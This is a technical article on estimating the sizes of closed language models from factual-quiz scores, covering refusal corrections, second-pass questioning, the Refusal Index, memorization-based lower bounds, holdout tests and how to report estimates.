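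Part of the reason is that when the curve becomes twice as steep, the same difference in score corresponds to a smaller ratio of sizes. This alone would reduce Opus's ratio to about 1.5 and Grok's to about 2.3. Grok's ratio stayed well above that, so the gap between its two scores must have widened. In the July counts, Grok 4.20 without thinking guesses at practically every hard question, so removing the floors probably lowered that score more.

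For some smaller models, thinking appears to help or hurt depending on the scoring rule. The table shows the change in overall score, in percentage points, when thinking is on. The July column also reflects a revised question set.

| Model | k = 1 with floors (April) | k = 1 without floors (replication) | k = 0 (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +2.1 | −8 | +8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +1.4 | −14 | +4.2 |

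With thinking on, these models refuse less and give more right answers and more wrong ones. Scoring without a penalty counts only the extra right answers. Scoring with a penalty of 1 and no floors also counts the extra wrong answers, which outnumber the extra right ones. Adding floors hides most of those extra errors.

### Checks that would have caught the faults

A tester can catch an undocumented floor by running the scoring code on invented replies. A model that answers everything wrong should score −100% at k = 1, and one that refuses everything should score 0, but with floors both score 0. A reader could also have spotted the floors in the published table, where none of the 188 models has a negative tier score. Some of those models got nearly every hard question wrong, so without floors at least one tier score would almost certainly be negative.

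Sensitivity tests should vary the settings in combination. Li's April test covered seven penalties, all with floors on. Testing just two penalties, each with and without floors, would have revealed the problem.

To find wrong keys, a tester can list the questions on which several strong models from different developers give the same "wrong" answer. Independently trained models rarely share an error, so agreement suggests that the key is wrong or that the question fits more than one person or place. Sturb and LawrenceC found their two faulty manual questions by looking for questions that models answered much worse than the tier would suggest. After correcting a key, the tester must assign the question to a tier again.

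The software should record failed requests separately from refusals and retry them before anyone calculates a score. A sudden, unbroken run of empty replies may mean that requests are failing, especially if it begins partway through the quiz.

A tester can keep the judge's instructions fixed, record hedged replies separately and calculate the score twice, counting wrong hedges first as refusals and then as errors. If the two resulting size estimates differ by much, the result depends on how wrong hedges are counted, and the tester should report both estimates.

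## Asking refused questions a second time

A tester can ask the refused questions again and require an answer. This lets the tester count how many answers the model knew but withheld, rather than rely on an assumption about refusals.

### The procedure

1. Run the quiz with the normal prompt and record each reply as correct, wrong or refused.
2. Ask only the refused questions again, with an instruction to always give an answer.
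3. Add the new correct and wrong answers to those from the first run.
4. Correct the total for lucky guesses.

In the invented example of two models that have each stored 600 of 1,000 facts, the refusing model gave 450 right answers and declined 550 questions. When asked those 550 again, it gives the 150 answers it knows and guesses at the other 400, getting about 20 right. This brings its total to 620 right and 380 wrong, the same as the guessing model's. Deducting 0.053 points for each wrong answer gives both models a score of 600.

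The third model in that example had stored only 450 facts but produced the same counts as the refusing model in the first run, so no scoring formula could separate the two. A second pass does separate them, because the third model gets only about 27 of the 550 refused questions right, all by luck, and its corrected estimate is about 450.

The share of refused questions that a model knows is

q = (a − g) / (1 − g)

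where a is its accuracy on the second pass and g the chance that a guess succeeds. For the refusing model, a is 170/550, or 31%, which gives a q of 27%.

Before converting the new score into a size, the tester should run the same second pass on the open-weight models and refit the size curve. Otherwise, only the target model gets credit for second-pass answers. The tester should leave refusals on other grounds, such as privacy, out of the second pass and report them separately.

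### The Refusal Index

Pan and colleagues used two passes to measure how well a model chooses which questions to refuse. They tested 16 models on SimpleQA, on a set of questions drawn from Wikipedia, and on three datasets in which the model also receives a passage that may be misleading, contradictory or missing the answer.

For each question, a model has some probability of refusing and some probability of being wrong if it answers. The Refusal Index is Spearman's rank correlation between these two probabilities, which compares how the questions rank on each. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if its refusals are unrelated to its errors.

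A tester can't observe these probabilities directly, but two passes provide two yes-or-no outcomes per question: whether the model refused at first, and whether its eventual answer was wrong. These are approximate counts for Claude Sonnet 4 per 100 SimpleQA questions, calculated from its published rates:

| | Eventual answer right | Eventual answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answered at first | 9 | 6 |
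| Refused at first | 17 | 68 |

Pan and colleagues assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for the model's reluctance to answer and one for the question's difficulty, and that these follow a two-variable normal distribution. The model refuses if reluctance exceeds one cutoff and would answer wrongly if difficulty exceeds another. Sonnet 4's refusal rate of 85% sets the first cutoff, and its error rate of 74% sets the second.

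That leaves only the correlation ρ between the two scores. If ρ were 0, the refused questions would include 85% of the 74 wrong answers, or about 63. They actually include 68, which requires a ρ of about 0.54. A standard formula converts this to a rank correlation:

Refusal Index = (6/π) · arcsin(ρ/2) = 0.52

The same assumptions predict how accuracy falls as a model refuses more questions. The curve starts at the accuracy the model would have if it answered everything and reaches zero when it refuses everything. With an index of 0, the curve is a straight line, because the model is equally likely to refuse questions it would get right and questions it would get wrong. With a higher index, the curve bows above that line, because the questions the model refuses first are mostly ones it would get wrong.

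The refusing model in the invented example would get 62% right if it answered everything. Refusing 55% of the questions at random would leave it with 28%. It got 45%, the highest score possible when answering only 45% of the questions, so its index is 1. But it still refused 150 questions whose answers it had stored. The index depends on which questions a model refuses first, not on how many it refuses or how much it has stored. The useful part of the curve for estimating stored knowledge is its starting point, where the model refuses nothing.

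Pan and colleagues also calculated the index for the test in which accuracy and the F-score changed with the instructions. The four first-pass prompts differed in wording and contained ten sample replies each, of which none, one, four or six were refusals. The table shows the change from the run with the fewest refusals to the run with the most, divided by the average over the four runs.

| Model | Accuracy | Refusal rate | Refusal Index |
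|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | −0.40 | +0.93 | +0.06 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.47 | +0.95 | −0.19 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −0.84 | +0.43 | −0.07 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.96 | +0.54 | +0.14 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −1.31 | +2.04 | +0.42 |
| Average | −0.80 | +0.98 | +0.07 |

The average change of 0.07 makes the index look steadier than it is, because increases and decreases cancel. The average absolute change was 0.18, still far less than the change in accuracy. Gemma's index was the least stable.

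This stability is also the best evidence for assuming a normal distribution. A single run can't test that assumption, because once the refusal and error rates are fixed, the two-by-two table contains only one more number, and some value of ρ will always match it.

### How often forced answers are right

The published index, refusal rate and accuracy together determine how many refused questions a model answered correctly on the second pass. The last two columns below are calculated from these figures and could be off by a few points because the figures are rounded.

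| Model | Refused at first | Right in first run | Right when attempted at first | Right on refused questions | Right after both passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 36% | 38% | 59% | 36% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 9% | 58% | 20% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 34% | 36% | 16% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 19% | 32% | 16% | 26% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79% | 6% | 31% | 14% | 18% |
| Mistral Large | 43% | 19% | 34% | 13% | 25% |
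| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 16% | 32% | 11% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 93% | 2% | 37% | 7% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84% | 3% | 21% | 6% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 74% | 5% | 20% | 4% | 8% |

In the first pass, GPT-4.1 gave almost four times as many right answers as Claude Sonnet 4. After the second pass, its lead shrank from 25 percentage points to about 9, so refusals accounted for most of the original gap.

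Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1 70B refused almost the same share of questions, but of the questions each refused, Sonnet 4 could answer about three times as many as Llama. A high refusal rate alone is evidently a poor indicator of how much knowledge a model is withholding.

Every model did much worse on the questions it had refused than on those it had attempted. Assuming equal accuracy on both would greatly overestimate what the models know. A penalty of 1 would also overestimate what each of the ten models knows, because after refitting it effectively gives half a point for each refusal.

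These rates apply to SimpleQA and may differ on IKP. But if Claude Sonnet 4 also answered 20% of the IKP questions it refused, its score would rise from 51% to about 60%. Its estimated size on the existing size curve would rise from 49 billion to about 190 billion parameters, still well below the 1.1 trillion estimated for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The actual gain could be larger, since some of the questions Sonnet 4 refused were fairly easy ones in tiers 3 and 4.

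### What can go wrong on the second pass

Lucky guesses matter most when a model gets few of the refused questions right. If 5% of guesses succeed, Claude Sonnet 4's 20% correct gives a q of about 16%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's 7% gives about 2%. Qwen2.5 72B's 4% could all be lucky guesses. At the same rate, luck would also account for about half of GPT-5 mini's gain when Kalai and colleagues told it never to abstain.

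Some models may keep refusing, though Pan and colleagues found that most models rarely refuse when told to answer. They counted the remaining refusals as wrong, but counting them separately is safer. If the refusing model still declined 50 of its 550 questions, its accuracy would be uncertain by up to 5 percentage points, which corresponds to a factor of two in model size on IKP's curve.

Pressure to answer could also make the answers worse. To check this, Pan and colleagues compared grades between pairs of prompts, using questions that a model had answered under both. The grades agreed more than 90% of the time, including when one prompt demanded an answer.

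This agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because if a model gets 20% of its answers right, two unrelated sets of grades would already agree 68% of the time, mostly because both grades would be "wrong". The comparison also leaves out the questions the model refused, where pressure might have the most effect. A tester can at least repeat a random sample of the answered questions with the second-pass prompt and see whether accuracy drops.

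### Facts that one attempt misses

A model that gives a wrong answer on the second pass may still have stored the fact in a form that the question doesn't elicit.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They gave each model the original text up to just before the answer, and asked it to continue the text or answer a question about it. They called a fact "encoded" if the model was right in more than half of its graded replies to either task. They called it "known" only if the model also passed four ordinary questions without the text, two of which reversed the fact. For example, one question might ask where Oasis played its first gig, and the reverse would ask which band played its first gig at that club.

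GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but when answering without thinking, they failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited pages. But it could directly recall only 63% of the encoded facts from the least-visited pages, compared with 85% from the most-visited pages.

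These figures overstate what asking a second time would miss, because a fact counted as known only if the model passed all four questions. A quiz normally asks each question in one direction, and GPT-5 recalled more of the encoded facts on direct questions (83%) than on reversed ones (74%). The surrounding text may also have helped models guess, though Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts.

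The encoding test would help little in estimating the sizes of leading models, because nearly all of them would get almost full marks. It does separate smaller models. For example, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter version.

In models designed to think before answering, Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, but only 5% to 20% of those that were not encoded. If thinking mainly helped the models guess, the two rates should have been closer.

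*Thinking to Recall* (2026) identifies two reasons why reasoning helps even with simple factual questions. Generating more tokens gives the model more computation before it answers, regardless of their content. Writing down related facts also makes the correct fact easier to retrieve.

A second pass with thinking on should find more stored facts than one with thinking off. On IKP, Li found that the benefit of thinking was greatest in tiers 3 and 4 and disappeared in tier 7, as expected if few models had stored the tier 7 facts. Thinking can also make a model refuse more, but requiring an answer should remove most of that effect. Testers should use the same setting for every model, or record results under both.

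### Repeated sampling and signals inside the model

Another option is to ask each question many times. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The correct answer to each question was a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author.

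| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer, always choosing the most probable next token | 21.2% |
| The most common of the 1,000 answers | 22.0% |
| The answer that a classifier of the model's activations ranked highest | 23.7% |
| The same classifier, with the right answer added if it was missing | 32.0% |
| At least one right answer among the 1,000 | 44.3% |

Taking the most common answer improves accuracy by less than one percentage point, so repetition alone reveals little additional knowledge. Counting a question as known if any of the 1,000 answers is right would credit far too many lucky guesses. If each guess had an independent 1% chance of being right, a model with no knowledge of the answer would almost certainly guess it at least once.

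The classifier's results suggest that the model's activations contain some facts that the model doesn't output. When asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine, Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and never produced the expected answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. Yet the classifier ranked "Volvo Buses" above every wrong candidate. In about 9% of questions, it ranked the right answer first even though the model had never generated it.

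Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right answer ranks higher. By this measure, rankings based on activations showed 40% more knowledge on average than the best rankings based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, although the two models are almost the same size. If differences that large also occur among commercial models, even a perfect correction for refusals would leave some models looking smaller than others that store just as much knowledge.

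However, ranking a supplied right answer is easier than producing it. A quiz also can't measure stored knowledge of a fact that the model can't produce however it is asked. The method requires access to activations, which companies don't provide for closed models.

*Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2023) takes a different approach to phrasing and lucky guesses. It compares the probability a model assigns to the right answer across many wordings of a fact with the probability it assigns to the same answer when the prompt leaves out the subject or the relation. For "Shakespeare worked as a playwright", for example, one comparison replaces Shakespeare with other people. If "playwright" is just as probable for them as for Shakespeare, the model gets no credit for knowing his occupation. This method corrects for lucky guesses on each fact separately,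 but it requires token probabilities that many commercial services don't reveal.

### Size estimates from famous texts

A tester can avoid questions altogether by having models continue texts they have almost certainly seen. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, estimated size from 37 texts, including *Alice in Wonderland*, *Hamlet* and the US Constitution. One of the prompts even tells the model to give its best guess if it is unsure. The procedure has four steps:

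1. Take passages of six lengths, from 4 to 24 words, at 100 random places in each text for each length. Ask the model for the next word with five different prompts, and count the prediction as right if any of the five replies is right.
2. Do the same with four recent, obscure works. Subtract the accuracy on these from the accuracy on the famous texts, which separates memorization from a general ability to predict words.
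3. Combine the 444 resulting numbers, with and without the subtraction, into a single index z. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, chooses the weights so that z captures as much of the variation between models as possible.
4. Fit a curve to models of known size: size in billions = 41.18 · e^(0.62z).

Each additional unit of z multiplies the estimated size by about 1.9. The fit had an R² of 0.95 on 19 models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, all of them dense (they use all their parameters for every token). When Nikolić left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, every estimate was within a factor of 2 of the actual size.

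One of those models was Hermes 3, which has 405 billion parameters. Its refusals lead IKP to underestimate that number by a factor of 18. A method that asks no questions evidently avoided that error. But the test was easier than it looks, because the fit still included Hermes 4, which is the same size. If both had been left out, the largest model in the fit would have had 124 billion parameters.

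For mixture-of-experts models, the method gives only a lower bound. Nikolić halves the estimate from the curve, then looks for the largest dense model that the target beats by a statistically significant margin across the texts. The bound is the halved estimate or the size of that dense model, whichever is higher. For all 16 such models tested, the bound was below the true size, ranging from 11% to 86% of it. The halving is necessary because the unhalved estimate can be too high. For WizardLM-2 8x22B, which has 176 billion parameters, it was 302 billion.

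Since closed models may also be mixtures of experts, they get lower bounds too. The IKP estimates in the table use no penalty.

| Model | IKP estimate | Lower bound from famous texts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49 billion | 405 billion |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion | 111 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 78 billion | 35 billion |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 billion | 49 billion |

The lower bound for Claude Sonnet 4 is more than twice the top of IKP's 90% prediction band, which is about 157 billion. This is independent evidence that refusals make Sonnet 4 look too small on IKP. The figures for GPT-4.1 don't conflict, because a true size of 2.2 trillion would be above the lower bound of 111 billion.

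IKP's estimate is lower for Claude Haiku 4.5 than for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Nikolić attributes the drop to IKP's penalty for wrong answers combined with stricter refusals. But Li's revised scores have no penalty and still fall, from 54.3% to 47.1%, so refusals alone could be responsible. Nikolić also infers from the equal lower bounds for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 that OpenAI has stopped increasing its models' size. Equal lower bounds don't support that conclusion, since the true sizes could be very different.

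The method also assumes that all developers trained on the famous texts to a similar extent. To check this, Nikolić ranked the texts by how well each model predicted them. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.91 between models, compared with 0.43 for the four obscure works. This shows that the same texts are easy for different models to predict. However, the check would miss a developer that repeated all the famous texts twice as often, because this would raise the model's size estimate without changing its ranking.

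Post-training can still affect the result. A model must reply with exactly one word, so it may lose credit for text it has memorized if it adds a comment or misunderstands the task. Using five prompts reduces this risk. The curve is based on instruction-tuned models, so it already includes the typical effect of instruction tuning, but Nikolić did not compare these models with their base versions. Dong and colleagues found that instruction tuning sometimes made models less reliable at producing correct facts, and heavy fine-tuning on a specialty such as programming could similarly erase literary text.

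Removing questions doesn't prevent every kind of refusal either. A company may train a model not to reproduce books, or filter its output. Most of the 37 texts are old enough to be out of copyright, and a request for one word is less likely to trigger such a restriction than a request for a page. If a restriction applies, the model looks smaller than it is, so a lower bound stays valid but becomes less informative. A tester could detect a block on particular books from an unusual ranking of the texts, but a model with a general tendency not to continue any of them would look the same as a smaller model.

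## Testing a correction on models of known size

Outsiders can check whether a penalty or a second pass improves a size estimate only by trying the same correction on models whose makers publish their size. A good correction should raise estimates that refusals have made too low, lower those that lucky guesses have made too high, and leave alone those that were already about right. Li's published results allow a rough version of this test. They suggest that a penalty weakens the link between refusals and errors but makes some good estimates less accurate.

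### Holding out one model at a time

Testing a size curve on the models used to fit it overstates its accuracy. Li avoided this by predicting each model's size from a curve fitted to the other 92. The predictions were within a factor of 2 of the known size for 72% of the 93 models, and within a factor of 3 for 86%.

R² was 0.907 in this test and 0.910 in the ordinary fit, which shows that no single model determines the curve. However, removing one point out of 93 rarely changes a fitted line much.

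The test is easier than estimating the size of an unfamiliar commercial model, partly because many of the 93 models are related. For example, when GLM-4.6 is held out, the curve is still fitted to GLM-4.7, and Li's comparison of their wrong answers suggests that one descends from the other. The curve overestimates the size of both models by a factor of about 3. Holding out all of a developer's models together would be a stricter test.

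The largest model has about 12,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, so a curve can achieve a high R² just by separating small models from large ones. The typical error for the 34 mixture-of-experts models with at least 100 billion parameters was a factor of 1.55, slightly larger than the 1.48 for the full set.

A tester who chooses the penalty by how well it fits must also choose it without using the held-out models. Otherwise, the penalty is tested on models that were used to choose it.

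### The models left out of the fit

Li tested 100 open-weight models of known size but fitted the curve to 93, leaving out models with extreme refusal rates and models that post-training had degraded. Including all 100 lowers R² from 0.910 to 0.815, so the unexplained share of the variation rises from 9% to 18.5%.

The hold-out results therefore say little about models that refuse most hard questions, such as Claude Sonnet 4.

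Li's full results table has 53 open-weight entries with at least 70 billion parameters, counting the same model with and without thinking as two. Only two of them refused more of tier 5 than Sonnet 4:

| Model | True size | Refused in tier 5 | Estimate without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 3 | 405 billion | 93% | 22 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Nex-N1 | 671 billion | 99% | 8 billion |

The second model appears from its name to be a retrained version of DeepSeek V3.1. The original scored 58.9%, which gives an estimate of about 150 billion parameters, and the retrained version scored 38.4%. In tier 4, correct answers fell from 72% to 22%, wrong answers fell from 8% to 4%, and refusals rose from 20% to 74%. The retrained version may have withheld answers or lost them, but either way the estimate fell by a factor of about 19 without a matching change in the number of parameters.

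Other large errors are not caused by refusals. MiniMax M1, which has 456 billion parameters, answered 34% of the tier 1 questions wrongly. A model of that size has surely stored facts as basic as the capital of Norway, so the estimate of 16 billion parameters probably reflects a fault in the model or in the test run. A penalty for wrong answers would lower the estimate further.

### Models built on the same weights

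Models trained from the same base provide a natural experiment because they are the same size and start with the same stored facts. NVIDIA built Nemotron-70B from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Both models correctly answered 81% of the tier 5 and 6 questions that at least one of them answered correctly.

In his discussion of the hold-out test, Li reports estimates of 7.0 times the true size for Nemotron-70B, about 3.5 to 4.2 times for Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, and 0.17 times for Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 109 billion parameters. But his full results table gives very different figures. The discussion seems to describe the first version of IKP, since applying that version's penalty of 1, score floors and size curve to the current counts gives ratios of about 5.6, 3.5, 4.0 and 0.2.

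The figures without a penalty in the table below come from the full results. Those with a penalty are approximate and come from applying the refitted July curves, with floors, to the tier results. A ratio of 1 means the estimate equals the true size.

| Model | Tier 5: correct / wrong / refused | Ratio at k = 0 | Ratio at k = 0.25 | Ratio at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22 / 4 / 74% | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
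| Llama 3.3 70B | 30 / 9 / 61% | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Nemotron-70B | 24 / 3 / 73% | 1.2 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 22 / 43 / 35% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.16 |

Without a penalty, the estimates for the three 70-billion-parameter models are reasonably good, even though these models refuse most of tier 5. A penalty of 1 gives them too much credit for refusals and makes all three estimates too high. It also narrows the spread between the estimates from about a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.5, even though they become less accurate.

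Some of the refusals did hide knowledge. In tier 4, Nemotron's refusal rate was 12 percentage points lower than Llama 3.1's, while its rate of correct answers was 11 points higher and its rate of wrong answers only one point higher.

Scout seems to have stored fewer facts than its size suggests, although Li attributes its low estimate to heavy refusal. In tier 4, Scout answered 44% of the questions wrongly and refused only 11%. To score as well as a typical model of its size, it would have to know roughly 35% of the answers it withheld. Most of those are in tiers 6 and 7, and Scout was right on only 12% of the tier 6 questions it attempted. Applying a penalty makes its estimate worse.

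### The same model with and without thinking

Turning thinking on or off doesn't change a model's number of parameters, so its estimated size should be the same either way. Across Li's 30 pairs, turning thinking on changed the score by between −11.0 and +17.3 percentage points. On the size curve, those limits correspond to a fivefold decrease and a twelvefold increase in estimated size.

Seven of the pairs have a published size, so we can check whether a penalty brings the estimates closer to that size as well as to each other. The arrows run from thinking off to thinking on, and the ratios at k = 1 are approximate.

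| Model | True size | Ratio at k = 0 | Ratio at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 0.11 → 1.4 | 0.30 → 1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 5.4 → 4.1 | 4.0 → 3.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 0.6 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.1 |
| MiMo V2 Flash | 309 billion | 1.1 → 1.1 | 0.7 → 0.8 |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 1.8 → 1.7 | 1.3 → 1.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 754 billion | 1.4 → 1.5 | 1.3 → 1.3 |
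| Hunyuan A13B | 80 billion | 0.05 → 0.08 | 0.05 → 0.05 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro, which refuses far more often without thinking, provides the strongest evidence for a penalty. A penalty of 1 shrinks the gap between its estimates with and without thinking from a factor of 12 to about 3.5 and brings both closer to the true size. The penalty also improves the estimates for DeepSeek V3.2 without thinking and for GLM-5 in both settings.

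The correction makes the estimates worse for MiMo V2 Flash, which guesses at most hard questions but had nearly exact estimates before it. The estimates for DeepSeek V4 Flash are far too high under either scoring method. That model has apparently stored an unusually large number of facts for its size, and its refusals and guesses contribute little to the error.

The two estimates in a pair can agree and still be wrong. For Hunyuan A13B at k = 1, both settings give about 4 billion parameters, although the model has 80 billion.

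### Plotting errors against refusals

These comparisons cover only a few models. A fuller test would check whether errors across all models of known size still depend on how often a model refuses, at each penalty a tester might use:

1. Choose a penalty k, hold out one developer's models and fit the size curve to the rest.
2. Estimate the held-out models' sizes and record each error as log₁₀(estimated size / true size).
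3. Repeat this for every developer, then plot the errors against the share of questions refused and, separately, against the share answered wrongly.
4. Repeat the whole procedure for each k.

If refusals lower the estimates, the errors will slope downwards as the refusal share rises. A successful correction would flatten that slope without increasing the overall scatter.

Nobody seems to have published this test. Li's sensitivity analysis gives R² and the typical error at each penalty, but doesn't separate models that refuse often from those that rarely do. His full results allow a rough version of the test for the 53 entries with at least 70 billion parameters. The table groups these entries by how often they refused in tier 5 and gives the median ratio of estimated to true size. The estimates come from the full curves, with no models held out. One or two entries have errors so close to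 a factor of 2 that they could fall on either side of it.

| Refused in tier 5 | Entries | Median ratio, k = 0 | Median ratio, k = 0.25 | Median ratio, k = 1 | Within a factor of 2, k = 0 | Within a factor of 2, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10% | 16 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 10 | 10 |
| 11% to 50% | 24 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 20 | 19 |
| More than 50% | 13 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 5 | 2 |

Without a penalty, the median ratio is about six times as high for the models that refuse least as for those that refuse most. A penalty of 1 reduces this difference to about three times, but it also reduces the number of estimates close to the truth from 35 to 31 out of 53. Among the models that refuse most, it raises the low estimates too little and makes the estimates for the Llama models and Nemotron too high.

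The pattern may also exaggerate the effect of refusals. A model that has stored unusually few facts for its size gets a low estimate and also has more questions it ought to refuse, so errors and refusals would be correlated even if no model ever withheld an answer it knew. A tester can reduce this problem by measuring refusals as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, which depends less on how many facts the model has stored. A better check would be to run a second pass on all the models and see whether the errors depend on the share of refused questions whose answers each model turns out to know.

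The rescoring test requires no new questions to any model, because Pine AI has released each model's results and the scripts for the hold-out test and the penalty sweep. A second pass would require new replies, but only to the questions a model refused. According to the guide, a full run of 1,400 questions costs about $0.10 to $3 per model. The guide also lists a newer version of the estimator that uses a "refusal interval" and a held-out split, which suggests that its developers are working on the same problem.

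### How to report an estimate

Until a correction passes such a test, a single figure for a model that often refuses is misleading. A useful report lets readers see how the estimate depends on the scoring and gives them what they need to recalculate it. For Claude Opus 4.7 without thinking, based on Li's July 2026 results, it could look like this:

| What to report | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|
| Counts, averaged over the seven tiers | 67.6% correct, about 5% wrong, about 27% refused |
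| Counts in tier 5 | 59% correct, 5% wrong, 36% refused |
| Prompt and settings | Instruction to answer directly and concisely; questions about researchers also invite the model to say if it doesn't know; temperature 0; one run |
| Questions and size curve | 1,311 questions after the removal of faulty ones; 93 open-weight models, refitted for each penalty |
| Floor rule | Negative tier scores raised to zero; no effect at k = 0 |
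| Estimate at k = 0 | 538 billion (band: 170 billion to 1.7 trillion) |
| Estimate at k = 0.25 | 761 billion (290 billion to 2.0 trillion) |
| Estimate at k = 0.5 | 916 billion (350 billion to 2.4 trillion) |
| Estimate at k = 1 | 1.2 trillion (450 billion to 3.2 trillion) |
| Estimate at k = 2 | 1.5 trillion (500 billion to 4.5 trillion) |
| Second pass | No result |

Together, the bands run from about 170 billion to 4.5 trillion parameters, a factor of about 27. This combined range is not a 90% band, because each band measures only the scatter of open-weight models around one curve. Scatter contributes more to the uncertainty than scoring does, since the penalty moves the central estimate by a factor of 2.8 while each band spans a factor of at least 7.

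The floor rule has little effect on the central estimate here because Opus 4.7 rarely answers wrongly. Removing the floors at k = 1 lowers that estimate from 1.2 trillion to about 1.1 trillion, but the band widens to between about 200 billion and 6 trillion.

The version of the curve matters more. The curve in Pine AI's guide converts the same score to about 1.2 trillion parameters at k = 0, more than twice the paper's estimate. A report should therefore state the slope and intercept it used.

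Running the missing second pass could also change the estimate considerably. If Opus 4.7 could correctly answer a fifth of the questions it declined, its score would rise by 5.5 points, and the existing curve would give about 1.2 trillion parameters. Refitting the curve to second-pass scores would probably lower that figure.

A report should also say what any lower bound applies to. Li calls the estimates for models that refuse often lower bounds. Apart from lucky guesses, Opus 4.7's score of 67.6% is a lower bound on the share of the answers it has stored. But the estimate of 538 billion parameters is not a lower bound on its size, because a model can store more facts than is typical for its size. For example, Llama 3 70B refused 59% of tier 5, and its estimate from the curve is still 1.6 times its true size.
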